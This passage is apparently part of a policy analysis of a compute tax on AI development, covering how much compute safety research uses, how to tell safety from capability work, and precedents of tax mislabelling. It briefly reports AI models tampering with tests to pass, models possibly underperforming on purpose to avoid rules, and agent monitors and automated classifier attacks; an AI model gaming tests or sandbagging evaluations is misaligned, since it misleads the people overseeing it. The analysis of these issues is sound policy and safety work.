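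The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If Anthropic did the same, safety research would take 3 percent of all its compute. One frontier developer spends at least 73 percent of its compute on uses other than paying customers. If research took 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety would take 4.4 percent. Gan's model assumes 5 percent. In Larsen and Dean's invented disclosure, research takes 68 percent of compute and non-capability work takes 4 of those 68 points, which is also about 6 percent.

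A small share of a frontier developer's compute is still a lot of money. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, and 3 to 4.4 percent of that is about $300 million to $440 million. The upper figure is roughly what the company spent on all its compute in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A 20 percent tax on the lower figure would cost $60 million a quarter, well above the £27 million that the UK's Alignment Project has raised in total.

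Anthropic warned against reading the 6 percent share as a measure of effort. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a company could take safety seriously and still report a low figure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives this caveat prominently in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), and most English coverage of the figure would have benefited from including it.

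One week is also a short sample. If the hypothetical developer finished a large training run and used $34 million less capability compute the next month, safety's share would rise from 6 to 9 percent with no change in the safety teams' work. Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which reporters have interpreted in two ways. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (胡 and 吕, 2026) takes it to mean that safety work received 12 percent of the compute used in AI-led research. EconoTimes takes it to mean that AI-led research used 12 percent of all research compute. On the first reading, the AI-led share of compute is twice as high for safety research as for research overall, so safety researchers at Anthropic already rely on agents more than their colleagues do. On the second, the figure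 does not measure safety research.

### Other developers

No other large developer seems to have published a comparable figure since. 吕 expects Anthropic's release to put pressure on rivals, but notes that comparing companies would require a common method and outside checks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps.

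Outsiders have tried to estimate the safety share from publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a LessWrong post, used a Google model to judge from the titles of the companies' research outputs whether each was about safety. The researchers caution that a list of papers isn't comparable with the front page of a company's website, and consider the Google DeepMind estimate closer to the true share of researchers' time. Even a perfect estimate of researchers' time wouldn't give the share of compute, for the reason in Anthropic's caveat.

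### What each kind of work needs

The amount of compute interpretability research needs depends mainly on the size of the model under study. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for decoding the internal numbers of its small Gemma 2 models. Making it took about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version, and the team stored about 20 million gigabytes of recordings of those numbers. Frontier developers don't publish the equivalent figure for their own models, which are far larger. Once somebody has built such tools, other researchers can use them with little compute.

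Many alignment training experiments need very little compute. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A small university team can afford an experiment like that. At the other extreme, training a full-size model from scratch on filtered data costs about as much as training a commercial model of that size.

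Red-teaming used to depend on people's time and is starting to depend on compute. From April to September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company then tested an automated attacker on the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. The attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human effort took weeks to months. Anthropic gives no compute cost, so outsiders can't tell how much a tax would add to the cost of this kind of testing.

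Some evaluation work uses almost no compute. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team studied internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Access was the main obstacle, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. A compute tax would have added little to the project's cost.

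The misuse classifiers that screen customers' traffic can use a lot of compute. Anthropic's first version, which Sharma and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic system that uses a fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier. A check that needs little compute reads all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Anthropic made this saving without a compute tax, which suggests developers already had good reason to economise on classifiers.

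Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents. In August 2026, according to IT之家, its live monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and staff read the 50 or so most serious. This work uses some compute for every action but needs very few people. To spend less on it, a company has to build a cheaper monitor or watch less closely.

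### Whether chips or people hold the work back

Jan Leike, one of the two leaders who resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. Insiders supported his account, telling Fortune that the team's requests for chips were repeatedly refused. More compute would probably have helped the team, because it had staff, a research plan and a problem that calls for large models, but this is only one team.

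Others think safety research mostly lacks good ideas and people able to pursue them, in which case a tax on chips would do it little harm. Anthropic's caveat fits this view. The UK Alignment Project's many unsuccessful applicants suggest that money is short, though not necessarily chips. Gan's model allows for both possibilities. If much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, extra chips help relatively little, and slowing capability research becomes more attractive because it gives safety researchers more time.

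Chips and staff can both limit the same project. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for how the two combine to improve AI software:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

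If a 20 percent tax cuts a team's compute by a sixth and the team keeps its staff, its progress slows by 7.9 percent under Greenblatt's formula. That formula is about AI software in general, and safety research may depend less on compute. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour, the same cut would slow progress by 3.6 percent.

The formula also helps interpret Anthropic's 6 percent. Under Greenblatt's exponents, a company that divides its research budget well spends 45 percent on compute and the rest on staff. If capability research works this way, but safety research has a lower exponent of 0.2 and should spend only 20 percent of its budget on compute, then safety teams with 17 percent of the research payroll would use 6 percent of the research compute. So the low share could come from neglect, or from a company that takes safety fairly seriously and gives its safety researchers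 about as many chips as they can use. Payroll figures for safety teams would help distinguish the two.

### When AI agents do the research

When AI agents do safety research, they use compute to do work that people would otherwise do. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing ideas, running tests and sharing results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. The agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

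A 20 percent tax would have added $3,600 to the agents' bill and nothing to the two researchers' salaries, but the agents would still have been cheaper. They would have cost about $223 for each percentage point they recovered, and the researchers would have had to work for about $2,560 each that week to match that. The tax would raise the price of safety research done this way without shifting much of the work back to people.

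Agents also raise the value of the chips that run experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, if agents gave a safety team four times as much labour and its experimental compute stayed the same, progress would increase only 2.1-fold. Each extra chip-hour of experiments would then add 2.1 times as much progress as before. Tadepalli argues that a company in this position has a strong incentive to buy research compute in proportion to the extra labour.

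METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below 50 percent, attributing some of the gain to added research compute, and concludes that the evidence supports rules restricting that compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but training compute is only part of the compute researchers use. Neither estimate separates safety research from capability research. If Tadepalli is right that experiments are holding back Anthropic's faster researchers, its safety researchers probably face the same limit.

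In the extreme case, AI agents do all the work, and taxed chips run both the agents and their experiments. Safety research would then be fully exposed to the tax, so cutting a team's compute by a sixth would cut its progress by a sixth, compared with 7.9 percent for a human team.

Nobody has fully automated this research yet. The agents did well on a problem with a clear score, and Lorica notes that METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. 吕 reports that the automated research intern OpenAI announced in September is weakest at deciding what to do and needs frequent human help on tasks longer than four hours. Much of the difficulty in safety research is choosing the question, so the human share of the work may shrink more slowly than in capability research.

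### Who loses most

A non-profit with a fixed grant has the least room to adjust. If it has $1 million for compute, a 20 percent tax that chip owners pass on in full cuts the compute it can buy by 16.7 percent. It would need another $200,000 to buy as much as before.

The hypothetical developer can protect its safety research completely. If it holds its spending at $100 million, it can buy 83.3 million units after the tax. It can keep safety at 6 million units and cut capability from 94 million to 77.3 million, a fall of 17.7 percent, compared with 16.7 percent if it cut both by the same proportion. Unlike the non-profit, a developer that cuts safety research after a tax is therefore choosing to do so.

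A compute tax would further reduce the compute available to grant-funded safety researchers, who already have far less than frontier labs. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the Alignment Project's largest grant of £1 million would cover renting about 50 H100 chips for a year, or 42 after the tax. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

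Rising GPU prices have already reduced what a fixed grant buys by more than a 20 percent compute tax would. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, so a fixed grant buys 23 percent less compute. Adding the tax would bring the loss to 36 percent. Epoch AI attributes the price rise mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a tax applied only to the largest developers and reduced that demand, GPU rental prices would fall, which would benefit outside researchers.

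A compute tax affects gifts of tokens and gifts of cloud credit differently. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the AI companies it works with give it access and tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A gift of a million tokens stays the same size under a tax because the company pays the extra cost, though the company might decide to give less. An evaluator that relies on gifts of tokens therefore avoids the tax, but it depends on the companies it evaluates. A gift of cloud credit in pounds or dollars buys less as soon as the tax raises prices. The Alignment Project's offer of up to £5 million in credits would buy about £830,000 less computing time.

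### The shift towards cheap research

Researchers on a fixed budget would also change what they study. A 20 percent compute tax raises a project's cost by 20 percent of the share of its budget spent on compute. The shares in this table are invented, but their order follows from the costs above.

| Project | Compute's share of the budget | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and company records | 2 percent | 0.4 percent |
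| Retraining a small model | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| Agents running many experiments | 90 percent | 18 percent |

The price differences are modest, so a 20 percent tax would shift researchers' plans only slightly towards theory, case studies and small models. Some of that shift would do no harm. *Emergent Misalignment* was based on cheap experiments, and shared tools such as Gemma Scope save other groups the cost of making their own.

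A compute tax would hold back research that requires large models, such as testing whether a method that removes deception from a small model still works on a frontier one. Developers' own safety teams can continue this research if their managers keep chips reserved for them. University groups and non-profits already struggle to get access to large models, and many would respond to higher compute prices by working on even smaller ones.

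## Whether safety and capability compute can be told apart

A safety exemption, a tax credit and a safety floor all require somebody to sort a company's jobs into safety and capability research, and some jobs are hard to sort. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends 1,000 chip-hours training a model on programming tasks, with a penalty whenever the model cheats by tampering with the tests that check its work. The chips do the same thing as in any run that makes a model better at programming, but the researchers' aim is safety, since they want a model that doesn't deceive its users. If the penalty leads the model to solve the tasks properly, the developer's next product will also write better code.

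Whether a compute job counts as safety research depends on whether an auditor judges it by what it physically does, its purpose, or what it ends up advancing. Each of these requires different evidence.

| Evidence | What the job does | Its purpose | What it advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Size, timing, and whether it is training or inference | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Code, data and project plans | Full detail | Usually clear, if the plans are honest | An informed guess |
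| Later results | Nothing new | Sometimes a mismatch with the plan | The best evidence, but late and incomplete |

Gan notes that chip records may be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs. But a safety experiment and a capability experiment of the same size can look identical in those records. Code is more informative. With the log that Larsen and Dean propose, an auditor could find the line of code that penalises cheating and see which scores the team was trying to raise. For jobs that only run a finished model, the auditor could read the model's output, unless the company had promised not to keep it.

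It may take a long time to see whether a compute job advanced safety or capabilities. Lifland warns that if companies delay training runs but keep improving their methods, unused progress builds up and can arrive in a burst when training resumes. A useful finding from a safety experiment could also go unused at first, so that nobody outside the company would notice its effect until the next big training run, perhaps long after the company had filed its tax return.

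### A definition that leans towards capability

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. The definition is meant to meet three requirements. A substantial cut in the compute used for these activities must slow AI progress substantially. That must stay true when companies rearrange or rename their work to escape the label. And the definition must be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a job, even if they disagree about how much the job helps capability.

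Westover and Sheffield point out that counting all of an AI company's work as capability would meet every requirement. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because it leaves room for outsiders to use the models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude some categories, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If officials found those two hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both exclusions, which would bring the definition closer to counting everything.

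They don't claim the definition measures whether a job improves capability, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure. They would rather count a harmless job as capability work than miss real capability work. They also care little about how the definition classifies jobs that need very little compute.

This preference makes sense for a limit on capability compute, which they designed it for, but it has different effects under other policies. Suppose officials wrongly count half of the hypothetical developer's safety research, 3 million units a month, as capability research. Under a 20 percent tax with a safety exemption, the mistake costs the developer $0.6 million a month. Under a hard cap, those units use up part of the allowance for capability research, and the developer might cancel the safety work to make room. Under a safety floor, the developer has to do another 3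 million units of safety work. The tax probably does the least damage to safety research, because the developer can pay it and continue the research.

Larsen and Dean's rule looks stricter because it counts any positive effect on capability, but they also describe exempt research as having "minimal" side effects on capability, which is a looser test. If any effect is enough, almost nothing is exempt, because even a failed safety experiment can teach a company something about training models. If a minimal effect is allowed, somebody has to decide how much is minimal. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to write, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use their exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capability.

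### Human feedback and models that cheat

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety research turning into a product method. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the main model trains to earn high predicted ratings. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, with about an hour of a person's time. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't write down, which is a central problem in alignment.

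Five years later OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent as much compute as training GPT-3.

Feedback training for a commercial model is now easy to classify as capability work. Larsen and Dean list training more capable AI as a central example of such work, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-counting supports the same classification. The backflip experiment is harder to classify. An auditor in 2017 would have found safety researchers, a safety purpose and a toy robot, and would probably have exempted the experiment.

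It also tests the idea that small jobs don't matter, because here a small amount of compute made a very large difference to the product. Westover and Sheffield could answer that the method was of little use without GPT-3, and that training GPT-3 would certainly have counted as capability work. That answer holds as long as the part of a capability advance that needs a lot of compute is still to come when the part that needs little becomes available. A company that already has a powerful model can use a method that needs little compute to improve it quickly.

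Experts still disagree about the overall effect of training models with human feedback. Some think alignment researchers gave companies the technique they still needed to build a commercial chatbot, which sped up the AI race. Others think companies would soon have found the technique anyway, and that it made the models safer.

Work on models that cheat at tasks includes running a monitor that catches cheating by agents already in use, repairing the faulty tests that let models cheat during training, and studying why models start to cheat and whether the habit spreads to other behaviour. Few people would call the monitor, which is a safeguard, capability research. Repairing the tests improves the training data, so it counts as capability under Larsen and Dean's definition, whatever the team's motive. The study of why models cheat is the disputed part. Westover and Sheffield would prefer to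 count it as capability unless it clearly qualified as narrow safety work.

Supporters of exempting the study can argue that cheating is an early form of a much worse problem, because a model that pursues its score instead of the task might do far more harm if it were more powerful. Opponents can argue that customers complain about cheating models, so companies will fix them without a tax break.

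Test scores could mislead an auditor about whether safety work also improves capability. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of its programming tests, but cheats on a third of the ones it passes. If safety work stopped the cheating and the model still solved the same problems, its score would fall to 40 percent even though it had become more useful. An auditor who looked only at scores would conclude that the work had not improved capability, or had even reduced it.

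### Interpretability and dangerous-capability tests

Interpretability used to look like one of the safest candidates for an exemption because much of the research was a long-term attempt to understand how models work, but it has become more practical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. The team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly, and it investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift to practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision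 for Interpretability* (2025).

A monitor that detects hidden deception is one of the clearest examples of narrow safety work. Research into the causes of misbehaviour is harder to classify. A method for finding the training data that led a model to cover up a forbidden action might also find the data that led it to make arithmetic mistakes. Anthropic's team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, and a better understanding of generalisation would help anyone who trains models.

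If the definition errs toward over-counting capability compute, the basic research would probably count as capability and the monitor wouldn't. Many interpretability researchers would object that monitors depend on the basic research, so taxing it would slow both. Someone more worried about spillover would see that dependence as a reason for concern, because capability researchers can build on the same research.

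Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Running a test doesn't change the model. Larsen and Dean classify evaluations as internal use of a company's models, a category they divide by whether the work has significant side effects on capability.

Most of the disagreement would be about how a company uses the tests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reports that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used benchmarks it had funded to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It also called for harder tests of AI agents. A company can train an agent on a hard task with an automatic score by feeding the score back into training. Even without that step, a developer that runs the tests every night can use the results to choose between training methods. The same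 test might therefore be safety work when outside evaluators run it once before release, and capability work when the training team runs it daily.

Sometimes a safety test requires capability training. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability to avoid stricter rules. It suggests checking for this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks. If a model improves much more than expected, it had probably been made to underperform. The test is done entirely for safety, but it trains the model in the skill that most worries people who want to slow AI down. The spillover to capabilities is small if the evaluators delete the fine-tuned model, but if the company keeps it, the company has a better research assistant and may have paid no tax on making it. An exemption for such tests would therefore need a rule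 on deletion, and an auditor could check compliance much more easily than the researchers' motives.

### When agents do alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that try to fix one kind of misbehaviour at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8. It searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, checks the results on safety benchmarks and tries to improve on them. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

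The code shows that the agents are trying to raise safety scores while keeping general capability about the same, so the experiments look like narrow safety work. But the system that runs them is close to one that does capability research. Somebody could replace the safety benchmarks with mathematics tests and use the same agents and chips, and most of the same code, to look for ways to make models better at mathematics. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models already outperform people on a task of speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time.

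A compute tax could exempt safety experiments and count the development of better research agents as capability work. Larsen and Dean's log would help classify the experiments, since it links each job to the agent that launched it. Improvements that safety researchers make to their agents along the way, such as a better method for choosing the next experiment, are harder to classify.

Whether safety and capability compute can be told apart depends partly on which field would benefit more from its use. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capability research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering than on new ideas. The post describes the model behind this forecast as highly uncertain. If the forecast is right,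 better research agents help capability more than safety, even when safety researchers build them. The post still recommends building tools to automate safety research now, and says companies should give safety researchers preferential access. A full tax on those tools would discourage people from building them.

### How much capability safety research produces

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure the overlap. It compared dozens of language models on safety benchmarks and general capability tests. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and with training compute. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability progress as safety progress. If a tax exempted any work that raised scores on such a benchmark, training a bigger model would qualify.

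According to its *Research Projects* page, the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, doesn't pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. An agency could apply the same test to exemption requests. The test would rule out a bigger model, but not a method that improves safety directly and is also very useful to capability researchers. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a summary from an AI safety textbook, sets the broader aim of speeding up safety relative to capability. A method with large spillover could still meet that aim if its benefit to safety was larger, so officials would have to measure both effects.

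Newer results suggest that researchers can raise safety scores without raising capability. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found left general capability largely unchanged, and worked on a safety benchmark the agents hadn't trained on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results show that the treated models didn't become much more capable, but not whether capability researchers could learn from the methods, which is the more important kind of spillover for a tax on AI progress.

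Without a measurement, people who model these policies have to assume a number. The AI Futures Project assumes that if companies spent 25 percent of their compute on safety research, this would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research, or one-fifth as much per unit of compute. This assumption applies to safety research that companies have to publish, a requirement meant to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research. Companies that could keep their findings private might choose safety projects that advance capability more.

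Spillover of one-fifth matters under strict limits, because spillover worth another 5 percent would double the 5 percent that the project's floors leave for capability research. The table uses Gan's formula for the pace of research to show how far those floors would lengthen Gan's 18-month scenario at different amounts of spillover. Capability research starts at 50 percent of compute in that scenario. The one-fifth row is the project's assumption, and the others are for comparison.

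| Capability gained from a unit of safety compute, relative to capability research | Effective capability share | Length of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 percent | 33 months |
| One-fifth | 10 percent | 28 months |
| One-half | 17.5 percent | 24 months |
| The same | 30 percent | 21 months |

If safety research advances capability one-fifth as fast as capability research does, this spillover removes 5 of the 15 months that the limits would otherwise add. If it advanced capability equally fast, only 3 extra months would remain. The effect is much smaller for the hypothetical developer under a tax. At the one-fifth rate, its 6 million units of safety compute would advance capability as much as 1.2 million units of capability research, on top of the 94 million it already does.

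Gan also asks what a regulator loses by fixing the compute shares before anyone knows how safety research works. The test covers 13 versions of safety research, differing in how productive it is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models and whether it also advances capability (spillover), among other things. In the ten versions without spillover, at Gan's main limit on lost customer service, the fixed shares leave the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. When spillover is possible, the gap can reach 5.9 points, even if customers can use all the chips that capability research eventually frees. Finding out in advance whether there is spillover would close this gap, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all.

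In Gan's model, the regulator limits how much service customers lose, and spillover reduces that loss because better models arrive sooner. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore move more compute into safety research, and one who didn't would require too little. The main harm from not knowing is a missed chance to do more safety research, whereas in the AI Futures Project's calculation spillover undoes part of a slowdown. Measuring spillover would help in both cases, but Gan's comparison assumes a free and perfect test, which nobody has.

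### A rate between zero and 20 percent

Officials don't have to choose between the full tax and none. Suppose that s is the amount a project advances capability per unit of compute, relative to ordinary capability research, and t is the tax rate on capability research. A graduated tax would charge the project:

s × t

If a safety project advances capability at one-fifth the rate of capability research, officials would tax a fifth of its compute. With t at 20 percent, its effective rate would be 4 percent. The developer would pay $0.24 million a month in tax on its 6 million units of safety compute, compared with $1.2 million under a uniform tax and nothing under a full exemption.

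The lower rate follows the same logic as the full one. If a unit of capability compute causes $0.20 of expected harm, a unit that advances capability a fifth as much causes $0.04. If that second unit also brings outsiders $0.30 of benefit, as in the earlier example, the government should pay the developer a net $0.26.

To set s, a regulator would first need to know how much ordinary capability research advances capability per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that there is no single figure, because different uses of compute contribute unequally. A graduated tax, applied consistently, would charge more than 20 percent on training like o1's, which gained a lot from little compute, so the regulator would have to rate capability projects as well as safety projects.

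The regulator would also have to measure what each safety project contributed, in the same units. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments learn to measure the capability of whole models, ideally with some private benchmarks that companies can't prepare for. That would show how fast a company was advancing, but not which project was responsible. A company could measure the effect of a new training method by comparing two small models, one trained with it and one without. The experiment would use compute, and the result might not hold for a large model. An insight that changes what researchers try next would be even harder to measure.

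How much a safety project advances capabilities also depends on what would have happened without it. If the developer's capability team would have found the same method a month later, the project only brought the advance forward by a month. Outsiders can't easily judge this, and the developer has a strong incentive to say that its capability team was close to finding the method.

An average rate for all safety research would avoid judging each project, but it can hide large differences between projects. Suppose the developer runs ten safety projects of 0.6 million units each. Nine do nothing for capability, and one advances it twice as fast as ordinary capability research. On average, the ten projects advance capability one-fifth as fast as ordinary capability research. A regulator with perfect information would charge the nine nothing and the last one 40 percent, for a total of $0.24 million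 a month. A flat 4 percent rate brings in the same amount but gives the developer no reason to prefer the nine harmless projects. The regulator probably couldn't identify the exceptional project until its results were in.

The government could charge every project the full 20 percent and refund most of the tax later, once auditors had seen whether the findings went into the company's main models. A company could afford to wait for its refund, but a non-profit with a fixed grant might not be able to.

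For a tax at this level, a rough estimate might be good enough. If the regulator knew only that s was between one-tenth and one-half, the right average rate would be between 2 and 10 percent. The developer's tax on safety research would be between $0.12 million and $0.6 million a month, and the government would still collect $18.8 million from capability research. If safety research grew to 25 million units a month, the tax on it would be between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, and a better estimate would be more useful.

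## What companies do when a tax depends on how spending is labelled

Even experts with no stake in the answer would disagree about how to label mixed research, and a developer would gain by labelling it as safety research. Under a 20 percent tax with a safety exemption, the developer would save $0.20 on every dollar of compute it labelled that way. No government has tried such an exemption, so the best evidence on how companies would respond comes from other taxes that treat similar spending differently according to its purpose.

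### Chinese firms just over the line

Under its InnoCom programme, China taxes corporate profits at 15 percent instead of 25 for companies that spend enough on research and development (R&D). Since a reform in 2008, the R&D spending needed to qualify has ranged from 3 percent of sales for the largest companies to 6 percent for the smallest. The lower rate applies to the whole profit, so a company gains a lot by reaching the threshold but nothing more by exceeding it.

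A hypothetical company has sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million, and it gets a tax cut if its research spending reaches 4 percent of sales. If it spends 3.5 million on research, it can save 1 million in tax by reporting another 500,000. It could do more research, or it could record some office costs as research.

Using tax records, Chen, Liu and colleagues found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that companies reported significantly more research in response to the programme, but that part of the increase came from relabelling. Some companies had reported administrative expenses as R&D (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The 2021 paper estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 percent of all reported R&D. Co-author Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato told the Duke Chronicle that firms were "gaming the system a little bit" (*Chinese companies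 leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018).

The other three-quarters of reported R&D was real, and the study estimates that doubling a firm's R&D raises its productivity by 9 percent. An earlier draft by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) put relabelling at 30 percent, but as a share of the increase in reported R&D, not of the total.

If the hypothetical developer relabelled at the published rate, it would report 7.9 million units of safety compute a month, of which 6 million would be real and 1.9 million falsely labelled. The government would lose about $0.4 million a month, a third of the $1.2 million that the exemption gives to real safety research. Most supporters of an exemption could accept that loss.

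### Red diesel

The United States taxes diesel that people burn on public roads, but not diesel they use for heating or farming. The fuels are nearly identical, so people could evade the tax by putting untaxed diesel in a truck. In October 1993 the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel, which distributors added before the fuel reached its buyers. An inspector who found red fuel in a truck's tank then knew that nobody had paid the road tax on it.

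Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose 26 percent after the change, while sales of heating oil, an untaxed substitute, fell by a similar amount. Truckers had not started driving a quarter more. If the whole rise was fuel that had previously escaped the tax, about a fifth of all road diesel had been untaxed before the change.

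Some evaders switched to other fuels. In a working-paper version, Marion and Muehlegger report that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which carried no dye, rose after the dye rule took effect. They also estimate that, before the dye, a 10 percent increase in the tax rate raised revenue by about 6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent if there had been no evasion. This is a problem for a government that wants to slow AI with a high tax, since a higher rate also makes a false label worth more.

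If the developer passed off a fifth of its capability compute as safety research, about 19 million units a month would escape the tax, and three-quarters of the exempt compute would be mislabelled. That is ten times the amount that the Chinese estimate implies, and neither amount is a forecast. Mislabelling could be easier to detect than it was with diesel, because the government would be watching only a handful of frontier developers rather than a great many sellers. But it could also be harder to prove, because a developer can often argue that its experiment really was about safety, while a trucker with red fuel in the tank has no defence.

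Compute can't be dyed to show its tax status, as fuel can, and a chip keeps no record of what a finished job was for, so the evidence has to come from the company's job logs.

Logs are weaker evidence than dye for two reasons. First, the developer writes its own logs and also pays the tax, whereas distributors dyed the fuel. Second, an inspector who found dyed fuel in a truck only had to see that the truck was on a road, while an auditor has to establish both that a log is accurate and that the experiment it describes is safety research.

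A government could exempt particular chips from the tax, which would work more like the dye that marks untaxed diesel. A cloud provider might set aside a cluster for safety research and send its logs straight to the auditors as jobs run. The provider wouldn't be fully independent, since it would still earn rent from the developer, but it would have less reason to cheat than the developer. However, safety teams couldn't easily borrow chips from the rest of the company when they were busy, and some of the reserved chips would sit idle at other times.

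### Meta's experimental data centres

A dispute over AI hardware and tax labels is already under way in the United States. On 30 September 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had told the tax authority, the IRS, that its AI data centres were "pilot models". Dina (2026), in *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments*, writes that the reporters relied on securities filings and four people with knowledge of Meta's operations. The label let Meta claim a research tax credit on chips it bought from Nvidia and others. Two of the four people said that Meta labels chips for AI data centres differently from chips for its standard ones.

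Congress created the credit in 1981. To qualify, a company must use experiments to resolve a technical uncertainty in developing a new or better product or process. The credit covers researchers' wages and research supplies, but normally not equipment that the company writes off over several years, such as a server. One exception can be a pilot model, a version of a product that a company builds to find out whether the design works. The cost of its parts can count as research.

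Meta's claim therefore depends on whether it is testing the data centre itself or just using it. A very large cluster with new networking and cooling could well perform worse than its designers hoped, which is a real technical uncertainty. But that doesn't seem to make every chip inside it a research supply, particularly if the company goes on to run its ordinary business there.

Meta's filings show that research credits cut its taxes by about $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly a sixth of the credit's nationwide cost to the government, as estimated by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks. These sums cover all of Meta's research, including its engineers' pay, and the company hasn't said how much comes from data centres. Dina reports that Meta began claiming the credit for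 data centres two years ago. Its other research was growing too, so data centres may not explain all of the increase.

Gioino (2026), in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*, reports that seven Democratic senators asked in a letter of 13 October how much of each year's credit went to chips, computing equipment and other data-centre materials. They wanted an answer by the end of the month, and wrote that subsidising the construction of data centres was "not close to meeting this standard". The senators included Ron Wyden, whose staff drafted the excise tax on data centres.

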